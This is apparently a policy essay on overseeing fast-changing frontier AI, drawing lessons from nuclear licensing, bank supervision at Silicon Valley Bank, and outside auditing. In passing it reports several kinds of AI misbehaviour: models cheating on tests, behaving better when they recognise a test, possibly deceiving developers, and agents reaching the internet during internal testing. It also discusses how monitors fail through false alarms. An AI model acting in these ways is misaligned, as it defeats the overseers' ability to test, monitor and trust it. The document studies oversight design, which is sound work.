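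Guerra and Khlaaf defend slow licensing in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The report responds to efforts to speed up reactor approvals so that nuclear plants could power AI data centres. They argue that licensing is meant to work out why a plant is safe, compare possible designs and explain the result. A company that uses AI to produce the paperwork faster may skip the thinking that the paperwork is supposed to record. They also object to relaxing radiation standards without a tested replacement. This is a good argument against rushing the analysis, but it does not show that every NRC rule was worth its cost, which Selin evidently also doubted.

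### Could licensing slow AI?

If regulation can produce stability, a government could perhaps license frontier models slowly enough for inspectors to catch up. Some heads of AI companies have called for a coordinated slowdown. But competition makes this harder for AI than for nuclear power. AI developers can sell to customers almost anywhere, whereas a household in Ohio could not buy electricity from a French reactor when American ones became expensive. A country that licensed models slowly might lose business, and perhaps military advantage, to one that did not.

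Copying is a further obstacle, because a regulator can revoke a model's licence but cannot get back the copies people have already downloaded. The best downloadable models are only months behind the leading models, so if one country barred its own developers from going beyond today's level, downloadable models from elsewhere might catch up within a year.

Training a model is easier to control than copying one. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, AI companies want between five and fifty gigawatts of extra power by 2028, and a large reactor produces about one. A government can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, and could require a permit before a company starts a large training run there. The permit would cover less over time if developers learned to get the same abilities with less computing power.

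Slow review could also make each new model differ more from the last. If a regulator took 18 months to review each model, as the AEC did for construction permits in 1970, developers would have a reason to pack more changes into each application. Inspectors' knowledge of the old model would then be less useful for judging the new one. Developers could also keep using the unlicensed model internally during the review, unless internal deployment also required a licence.

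### Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radiation escaped.

*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, blamed attitudes more than equipment. After years without harm to any member of the public, the belief that nuclear plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction". People equated meeting the regulations with being safe. Engineers had studied the largest pipe breaks thoroughly but paid much less attention to small failures that operators might make worse. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the reactor's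 supplier had warned that operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had wrongly turned off emergency cooling during a similar event. The engineer urged the company to send out clear instructions, but none followed.

The conviction also went beyond the evidence. US power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. By the rule of three, that many reactor-years without harm to the public are still compatible with a rate as high as one harmful accident about every 170 reactor-years. With 72 reactors operating, that rate would mean a harmful accident about every two years.

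The reactor damaged at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for only three months, though the accident is often cited as a failure of a mature industry. At about 900 megawatts, it was larger than any reactor the industry had operated ten years earlier. People had become complacent while the technology was still changing, so rapid change alone may not keep AI developers alert.

Davis-Besse became a clearer case of complacency in a stable industry. In March 2002 its owner, FirstEnergy, found a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the pressure, and it was not designed to. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

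There had been many warnings. The air coolers in the containment building seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but from then until May 2001 staff cleaned boric acid off them 28 times, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). Filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times. In its inspection reports, the NRC called these problems a "distraction to plant personnel". FirstEnergy made cleaning the coolers part of routine maintenance.

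The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. In 2000 it also stopped including minor findings in inspection reports, and the leak no longer appeared in them. In 2026 the NRC cut inspections for an uncomfortably similar reason, the industry's consistently strong performance.

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the agency and the industry had recognised the hazard about ten years earlier. They had judged it unlikely because they expected someone to notice a leak before it did much damage. Some NRC staff knew of tests in which boric acid dissolved steel at up to four inches a year, fast enough to get through the reactor lid in about 20 months, but most did not.

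Davis-Besse had nearly all the conditions that AI lacks, according to the case against transfer. The plant had a fixed, documented design and decades of relevant experience to draw on, the signs of corrosion were visible, and inspectors worked on site. These conditions evidently do not guarantee vigilance, but they did help in the end, because cracks at a similar plant in South Carolina led the NRC to request the inspections that uncovered the hole in the reactor lid before the lid failed.

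### How a warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar pattern at NASA. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven, because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of its boosters. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, their fixes appeared to work because the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance".

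Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules but, as Times Higher Education reports, found that their actions were consistent with NASA's rules. At each review, engineers compared the latest damage with what they had accepted at the previous one, so the standard shifted without anyone deciding to change it. If engineers accept 20% more damage at each review than at the last, by the tenth they accept about six times the original amount.

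An abnormal reading can also look acceptable because it follows a worse one. Unexplained leakage at Davis-Besse was normally about 0.06 gallons a minute, but it rose to as much as 0.8 in 1998, mostly because of a faulty valve. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve, leakage fell to between 0.15 and 0.25. An NRC inspection report called the work effective, although leakage was still at least two and a half times the normal rate.

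AI developers could easily make this mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than the older Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests, but its remaining rate of cheating may still be unacceptable. Setting a fixed limit in advance would help but would not be enough. The NRC had a fixed limit of one gallon a minute, and its inspectors worried less about the leak because it was well below that limit. They also needed to compare the leak with the plant's normal rate.

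Normalisation is much easier to see after a disaster. Engineers accept many small anomalies that turn out to be harmless, and an organisation that stopped work for all of them would get nothing done. It is more useful to ask at the time whether anyone can explain the anomaly. At Davis-Besse, NRC staff assumed that FirstEnergy understood the leak, but the company had not found its source.

### Does constant change keep people alert?

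People who inspect AI models are unlikely to get bored, which is an advantage over inspecting the same pumps for 30 years. New models regularly do things that their predecessors could not, and an institute that has just seen a model pass its hardest test has little reason to relax. But people can also stop responding because they get too many warnings. In the first minutes of the accident at Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

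Hospitals have studied this problem, which they call *alarm fatigue*, more closely. In a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, recorded alarms in five intensive care units for a month. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, and 89% of the heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues in Philadelphia later filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when a patient's monitor had recently given many alarms that needed no action. Busy nurses may be slower for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that the earlier alarms caused the delay.

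AI monitoring could easily produce similarly large numbers of false alarms, because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one agent session in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 90% of dangerous sessions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Staff would have to work through more than 100 false alarms for each real one. In June 2026, OpenAI let a hacking test continue after an alert. The decision shows how reasonable it can seem to explain a warning away, though one case is not enough to establish whether fatigue played a part.

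Little direct evidence exists on how AI inspectors' attention changes over time. The research from hospitals suggests that many new models and alerts would tire inspectors rather than make them more careful. Change also gives inspectors less time to learn what is normal, which makes it harder to notice anything abnormal. Rotating staff and cutting false alarms would probably do more for vigilance than relying on surprises to keep inspectors alert.

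### Differences of kind and of degree

Nuclear power also faced rapid change, a shortage of inspectors and the temptation to relax after a quiet period, so AI differs in these respects only in degree. That difference can still be enough to make an institution fail. An 18-month review is tolerable for a reactor that takes six years to build but useless for a model that its developer will replace in four months.

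AI differs in kind from nuclear power and aviation because a model can be copied. When Britain withdrew the Comet's certificate in April 1954, every Comet stopped flying. A developer can shut down a model even faster if it runs only on the developer's own computers, but nobody can recall the copies that other people have downloaded or stolen.

Testing also differs in kind, at least for models that behave better when they recognise a test. The Comet's cabin tests gave misleading results by accident, and investigators could find out why by studying the metal. A more realistic AI test may not solve the problem if the next model is better at recognising that it is being tested. The lack of a theory that predicts a model's abilities from its design may be only a difference of degree. Engineers in 1954 also knew little about fatigue in pressurised cabins, and they learned much of what they needed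 by putting a whole Comet in a tank of water and pressurising it until it broke.

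## Can oversight attach to the company instead of the product?

If models change too fast to certify one by one, a regulator could oversee the companies that make them instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were leading developers in 2023 and still are, but none still relies on a model from that year. *Entity-based regulation* gives a company legal duties because of the kind of company it is, whatever products it is making. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, sets out the case for applying this approach to AI.

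### The case for regulating developers

A law that regulates AI models has to specify which ones it covers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think any such criterion will soon go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which performed better partly because it used more computing power to reason before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's limit but outperformed many frontier models at coding. Counting the operations is also hard, since regulators would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs. A law could instead cover models with dangerous abilities, but then a developer could avoid regulation by not testing for those abilities.

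Laws about how AI is used affect far more people than laws about the companies that develop it. Under a bill that Texas legislators considered in 2025, an employer might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Laws about use would also do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people, since its users can rarely detect the deception.

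Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing the law on spending. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than the design of its models, and small companies would be exempt. California's SB 53 already considers company size alongside its computing-power threshold, applying some duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

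A regulator that oversees the company could examine dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such thefts. Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if a capable agent lacks dangerous biological knowledge but can query a weaker model that has it.

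A developer might have to report regularly on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or using. It might also have to report major decisions likely to make its systems much more capable. Nobody would need to settle whether an update counts as a new model, and the duty would cover models that never leave the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, from disclosure alone to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power.

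A developer might try to escape regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and so few companies spend this much that the split would be obvious. Dangerous abilities that spread to developers with much smaller budgets are harder to deal with, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Entity-based regulation is therefore best suited to dangers that appear first at the leading companies.

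### How supervisors watch a bank

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe financial product risky.

US regulators use *continuous supervision* for large banks. They assign a permanent team to each one instead of inspecting it occasionally. The team can demand almost any document, sit in on internal meetings and question employees. It spends most of its time reading the bank's daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports.

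Supervisors also make unscheduled inquiries and meet managers regularly, so they can ask questions that no form covers, such as how a manager became comfortable with a decision. They occasionally examine one subject in depth, often at several banks at once to compare them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and a supervisor of large banks, says its teams often change their plans for these examinations because of what they learn from day-to-day monitoring.

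The team then uses its judgement about how to respond. It may give informal advice, issue a formal finding that the bank must address, lower the bank's rating or seek an enforcement agreement. In 2014 the Fed had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies (companies that own banks), according to an essay by Michael Bennett on the online forum LessWrong.

### From banks to AI developers

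In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a similar system for AI. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports, ask for more when something worried them, and pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Wills argues mainly that governments do not yet know enough to write good detailed rules, and that supervision would let them learn before they commit to any.

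In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts supervision of an industry only where no other approach would work, where the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could achieve the goal.

Bennett builds on this proposal and argues that finance is a better guide for AI than nuclear power, even though the parallel between nuclear and AI catastrophes is more obvious. Inspectors live near reactors because they need to see physical equipment, but bank supervisors can do almost everything remotely, and in Britain they mostly do. Danger in nuclear power is also somewhat concentrated around new plants and designs, whereas a bank can get into trouble at any time. Bennett thinks AI resembles banking in both respects, since the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release.

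Supervisors would need the evidence the developer's own safety team relies on, such as records of the models' reasoning and versions of the models without safeguards. A team of 20 at each of six developers would total 120 people, fewer than the roughly 150 resident inspectors at US nuclear plants in 2022.

Bennett acknowledges that the comparison with finance is weak in one respect, because banks have widely accepted measures of risk and AI developers do not. Bennett takes this as a further reason for flexible supervision, since fixed rules would need such measures even more. But the lack of agreed measures also makes discretion harder to use, because an official who orders a developer to delay a valuable product will have to justify the order without one.

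### What supervisors saw at Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of bank supervision at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) bears directly on these proposals. SVB served technology companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. SVB had put much of their money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. California's bank regulator closed it that day.

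The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review, from the same spring, describes how much its supervisors already knew.

| Date | What supervisors saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Weak management of interest rate risk, on which SVB had exceeded its own limits on and off since 2017 | Mentioned the problem to SVB but issued no formal finding |
| November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in SVB's planning for a loss of deposits | Issued six findings but kept the rating for this area satisfactory |
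| May 2022 | Fundamental weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings |
| From July 2022 | SVB repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could meet withdrawals | Treated the shortfall as an "operational" one |
| August 2022 | Widespread weaknesses in management | Lowered SVB's ratings for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Unreliable forecasts of the effect of interest rates | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
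| February 2023 | Fed staff named SVB to the Fed's board as an example of a large bank with significant risks | Were still drafting an enforcement agreement |

Supervisors spent more than seven months on that agreement, and SVB failed before they delivered it. It had 31 open findings at the time, about three times as many as similar banks. One of them, on fixing security weaknesses in its computer systems, required "immediate attention" and had been open since June 2020.

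The review blamed a habit of seeking consensus and gathering ever more evidence, and found no unethical behaviour by supervisors. When the team found the weaknesses in November 2021, some staff doubted that they could reasonably lower a rating that colleagues had confirmed only that July. Staff also felt pressure from above to reduce the burden on banks and to prove their conclusions more thoroughly. In 2021 they dropped a planned enforcement agreement about SVB's computer systems because they expected policymakers not to support it. Scheduled supervision hours for SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing rapidly.

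Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues instead that supervisors were "plenty assertive", but about processes rather than the risks that destroyed the bank. The Fed's list of open findings partly supports this. About half concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers. Six concerned the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. Only one concerned interest rates, and supervisors issued it less than four months before the bank failed. Both explanations can be right, because the team spent much of its effort on lesser problems and was also slow to act on the serious ones it had found.

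In June 2023, Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, called for an independent review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. She announced the first results that September (Bowman, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). The review concluded that Fed staff knew, or should have known, about the bank's key vulnerabilities (Times of Oman, *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 2026). Bowman says they knew at least nine months before the bank failed (EconoTimes, *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*, 2026). But Campbell points out that these early findings assess three previous government reviews, so they add little independent confirmation (*SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, 2026).

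### What SVB implies for AI

SVB's supervisors had advantages that AI supervisors would lack. The bank had set numerical limits for itself and broken them, and its supervisors still waited for more evidence. An AI supervisor could nearly always find a reason to run one more test. Drafting SVB's agreement took seven months, and few models stay at the frontier for much longer than that, so after a similar delay the model that caused the concern could already have been superseded. After SVB failed, the US government protected all its depositors within days, including the uninsured, but no government could undo the theft of a model in the same way.

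Companies can also change the measurements that supervisors rely on. In April 2022, SVB responded to its excessive interest rate risk by changing the assumptions in its calculations, which lowered the reported figure without reducing the risk. It also adopted less conservative assumptions for its test of withdrawals. An AI developer could similarly revise a safety test that its model had failed. Some revisions would be legitimate, because tests do contain mistakes, so supervisors would need to run both versions themselves and compare the results.

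A threshold based on a company's size can delay supervision too. In 2018 the Fed raised the threshold for its more intensive bank supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. SVB crossed the new threshold in 2021, and the team supervising it grew from about 8 people to 20, but its first official stress test was not due until 2024. The spending threshold for AI would work better in one respect. It includes planned spending, so a fast-growing developer could come under supervision before it had spent the money. That advantage would disappear if the law then gave the developer years to comply.

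### Capture by money and by outlook

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator favours the companies it oversees at the public's expense. Money can cause it, since a supervisor who hopes for a well-paid job at a bank has a reason not to annoy the bank. It can also happen without any such incentive, when supervisors who work with a company's staff every day, and admire them, gradually come to see its problems as the staff do. Bennett considers capture one of the few problems that are worse under supervision than under other kinds of regulation, because supervisors have wide discretion and do much of their work in secret.

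Supervisors of AI developers would be especially vulnerable to capture, because the developers pay more and many qualified supervisors would have worked for one of them. Some might sincerely believe that their former employer is the most careful developer and deserves the benefit of the doubt.

In a list that Bennett quotes, Wills proposes moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before they can work for a company they have supervised. Other remedies include sharing the work among several agencies, examining one issue across many companies, and appointing someone to argue against the team's view.

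Each of these measures has drawbacks. A long wait before taking an industry job would discourage applicants in a field that already has few. Rotation brings in supervisors with a fresh view but loses knowledge of the company, and the new supervisors may not act on the problems they find. SVB's new supervisory team took over in 2021 and soon found serious problems, but hesitated to overrule the rating it had inherited.

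Wills also suggests having other organisations review supervisors' work. The Fed already had an internal version of this. Staff in Washington rate the regional Reserve Banks on their supervision every year, and they rated the San Francisco bank's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022. But in practice the same Washington staff also help decide the supervised banks' ratings, so they were partly assessing their own work.

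The problems were not new. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that reviews after the 2008 financial crisis had found supervisors too deferential to banks, particularly in profitable periods, and slowed by a culture of consensus. Those reviews changed how the Fed supervised the largest banks, but they circulated mostly inside the Fed and nobody formally completed them. Supervisors who monitor a company continuously can therefore become less vigilant in good times, much as nuclear inspectors did.

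### Hiring outside auditors

Private auditors might provide expertise that governments lack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes audits of the whole company, including its internal models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

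The proposal accounts for how quickly models change. Each audit report would state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and the conclusions would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. Auditors would periodically study slow-changing matters such as safety culture in depth, while software continuously checked the parts that change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan also contributed to this paper, so its support for overseeing whole companies is not independent of theirs. Other contributors came from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might carry out such audits.

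The White House has since persuaded companies to accept auditors. On 3 December 2026 it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might check those controls.

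Four weeks is very little time to find six good auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people, including those at government institutes, work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Some companies may turn to large accounting or security firms, which know how to audit an organisation but have less experience testing whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

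### Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor?

Under most current proposals, the developer would choose and pay its own auditor, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, would require the largest developers to retain licensed private verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court. Ball (2025) suggested a stronger incentive in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, under which developers who volunteer for certification would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

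Supporters expect verifiers to compete by developing better methods. Verifiers might also compete by being lenient, because a developer that can choose among five of them has little reason to pick the strictest.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector? | Who pays? | Can the developer drop an inspector it dislikes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | The government | Usually the companies, through compulsory fees | No |
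| Licensed verifier | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | Probably, by switching to another on the list |
| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | Probably |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premiums | Only if another insurer will cover it |

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors gave far fewer false reports of compliance, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several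 things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. It is also much easier to recheck a chimney's emissions than to recheck an auditor's judgment about whether a model would deceive its developer.

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. This should lead to careful assessments of moderate risks. Insurers are less able to judge a catastrophe that has never happened, and a large enough one would bankrupt them whatever premium they had charged. In 1957, private insurers would not cover the worst nuclear power accidents, so Congress limited the industry's liability. Brundage and colleagues see promise in payment by insurers or regulators but recommend no particular model, because the evidence is so limited.

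Dismissal is easier to deal with. A publicly traded US company that dismisses its financial auditor must tell investors within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over its accounts. AI developers could accept the same rule for safety auditors without waiting for better tests or more experts. Replacing a strict auditor would then attract attention, though a developer could still choose a lenient one at the start.

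### Which assumptions remain?

Overseeing the company largely removes the need for a fixed description of the product, one of the four conditions that nuclear and aviation institutions take for granted. Supervisors still need to know who may stop a training run, who receives alerts from monitoring and who can overrule the safety team. These arrangements change, but supervisors can read about them in documents and ask the people involved.

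Overseeing the company also makes supervisors' experience more useful. A team that has watched a developer handle twenty alerts knows something about whether its staff investigate warnings or explain them away, and much of that knowledge will still apply after the next model is released. Supervisors would still need to test what the new model can do, because they can infer little about that from the developer's past conduct.

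Supervisors depend less on the developer to report incidents, because they can read the records themselves. But they still have to recognise an incident when they read about it. A supervisor at OpenAI in June 2026 could have seen the alert from the hacking test and agreed with the staff that the test could continue.

Inspectors' ability to see and understand what they inspect matters more when oversight attaches to the company. A licensing official can compare a plant with its approved design, but a supervisor with wide discretion has to decide what matters and when to intervene. Supervisors who don't understand the technical evidence can still check that the developer followed its own procedures, but those procedures may have little to do with the greatest danger.

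## Which kinds of review, reporting and testing survive rapid change?

A supervisor with wide powers over an AI developer still has to decide what to examine and when. Changes to a model could trigger reviews, employees could report concerns, and investigators with legal powers could examine incidents. Supervisors could also look for failures that nobody has reported. Each of these methods needs some, but not all, of the four conditions that nuclear and aviation regulators take for granted.

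### How a nuclear plant changes

Reactor operators replace pumps, rewrite procedures and install digital controls, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not review every change in advance. Section 50.59 of its rules sets out which changes need approval.

The operator first checks whether a change affects anything in the plant's safety analysis. If it does, the operator answers eight questions. Four are about whether the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment failure that engineers have already analysed. Two are about whether it could cause a new type of accident, or a failure with a different result. The last two cover design limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and the calculation methods behind the safety analysis. If any answer is "yes", the operator must get a licence amendment before making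 the change. Otherwise it may go ahead, but must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary within two years.

The weakness is that the operator answers the questions itself. Between 2009 and 2011, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant with new ones that had more tubes and different internal supports. It concluded that it did not need the NRC's approval for the new design as a whole. In January 2012 a tube leaked after less than a year of use, and inspectors found unexpected wear on thousands of others. The plant never restarted. The tubes had vibrated because steam flowed past them faster than a computer model had predicted.

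The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a version of change control for medical devices that use AI. Since December 2022, a company has been able to ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Suppose the device is software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. The company might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan must describe the data and the tests, set the score that the new version has to reach, and assess the risks of the change. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application; otherwise it keeps the old one. The company cannot use the plan to make the stroke detector look for tumours as well, because the intended use has to stay the same.

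A developer of frontier models could use such a plan for small changes, such as a new filter for dangerous requests. A new training run is much harder to cover because the developer can find out only afterwards whether the model could cause a new type of accident. The main review therefore has to come after training and before use, so somebody has to insist on a gap between the two.

### Thresholds and revised safety cases

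Developers already use capability thresholds to decide which models need stronger safeguards or a new review. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Ziosi describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, while government bodies verify the companies' claims about it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines a law with five principles. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, one of them would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. Another would require a risk assessment every time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. The second requirement is easier to apply because nobody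 has to agree on how capable the model is before the duty begins.

Reaching a threshold could also oblige a developer to revise its safety case by identifying the claims that the new model undermines. If the old safety case depended on the model being unable to break into a hardened network, the British tests of GPT-6 Astra would have invalidated it. If it relied on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, the developer would have to show that the monitor can still follow the new model's reasoning. Reviewers would need much less than a complete description of the model, since they only have to know what the old safety case depended on.

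But a threshold is useful only if the test for it is good. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. The hacking results suggest his doubt is justified. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the attack on the hardest British network, but GPT-6 Astra completed it in every finished run, so a developer that had waited for an occasional success before tightening its security would have had no warning.

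A lower threshold, such as completing half the steps of an attack, would give more notice but trigger more reviews of harmless models. Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that he would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. He thinks contested judgement calls about blocking particular models are unavoidable with today's science of risk assessment. He still wants governments to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

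### Waiting 60 to 90 days

Another of Amodei's principles would add the missing delay between training a model and using it. The principle addresses *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help to build better models, which in turn help to build even better ones. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

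Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. We can't tell much from the number about how serious the issues were, but it suggests there was useful work to do with the time.

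Critics mostly object that the 14-day wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude to finish. Six waits would then total only 84 days. The real delay could be even shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

In a simulation by Gould and Bostock (2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*), a 60-day wait delays superintelligence ("ASI") by about four months and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. Lifland estimates that the 60-day wait would delay an earlier milestone, the full automation of AI research, by about two months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting work, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also estimates that the six-week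 training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since other research continues.

These figures measure how much a wait slows AI down. A 60-day wait could help inspectors even if it slowed nothing, because some evaluators have had as little as five days with a new model. But it would help them only if the law also gave them the model at the start of the wait and gave someone the power to extend the wait if the results were bad.

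A developer could avoid the wait by making many improvements, none of them "significantly" greater than the last. The wait also wouldn't stop a model from getting onto the internet during an internal test, as OpenAI's agents did. Somebody would also have to decide when training had finished, although developers often use a model before then. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction inside a nuclear reactor. Operators know when to lower the rods because instruments measure the reaction continuously. AI has no agreed instrument like that, though OpenAI has proposed one.

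### Perplexity as a yardstick

In an essay on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested comparing models by their *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Models go through *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next fragment of a text, before later stages teach them to carry out tasks. After pretraining, testers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each fragment that actually came next. The average of −ln *p* is the model's *loss*, and

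perplexity = exp(loss).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that assigned every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, the same as a random choice between two equally likely options.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models has reached a set milestone. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the figure as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems, a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

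Developers know a model's loss before they teach it to act as an agent, and a falling loss gives some warning of a stronger model. Loss also accounts for more efficient training methods, which a limit on computing power misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee making this point, and calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

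In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in reply. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit by itself, because it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, including through reinforcement learning. According to The Rupture Brief's report of his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index.

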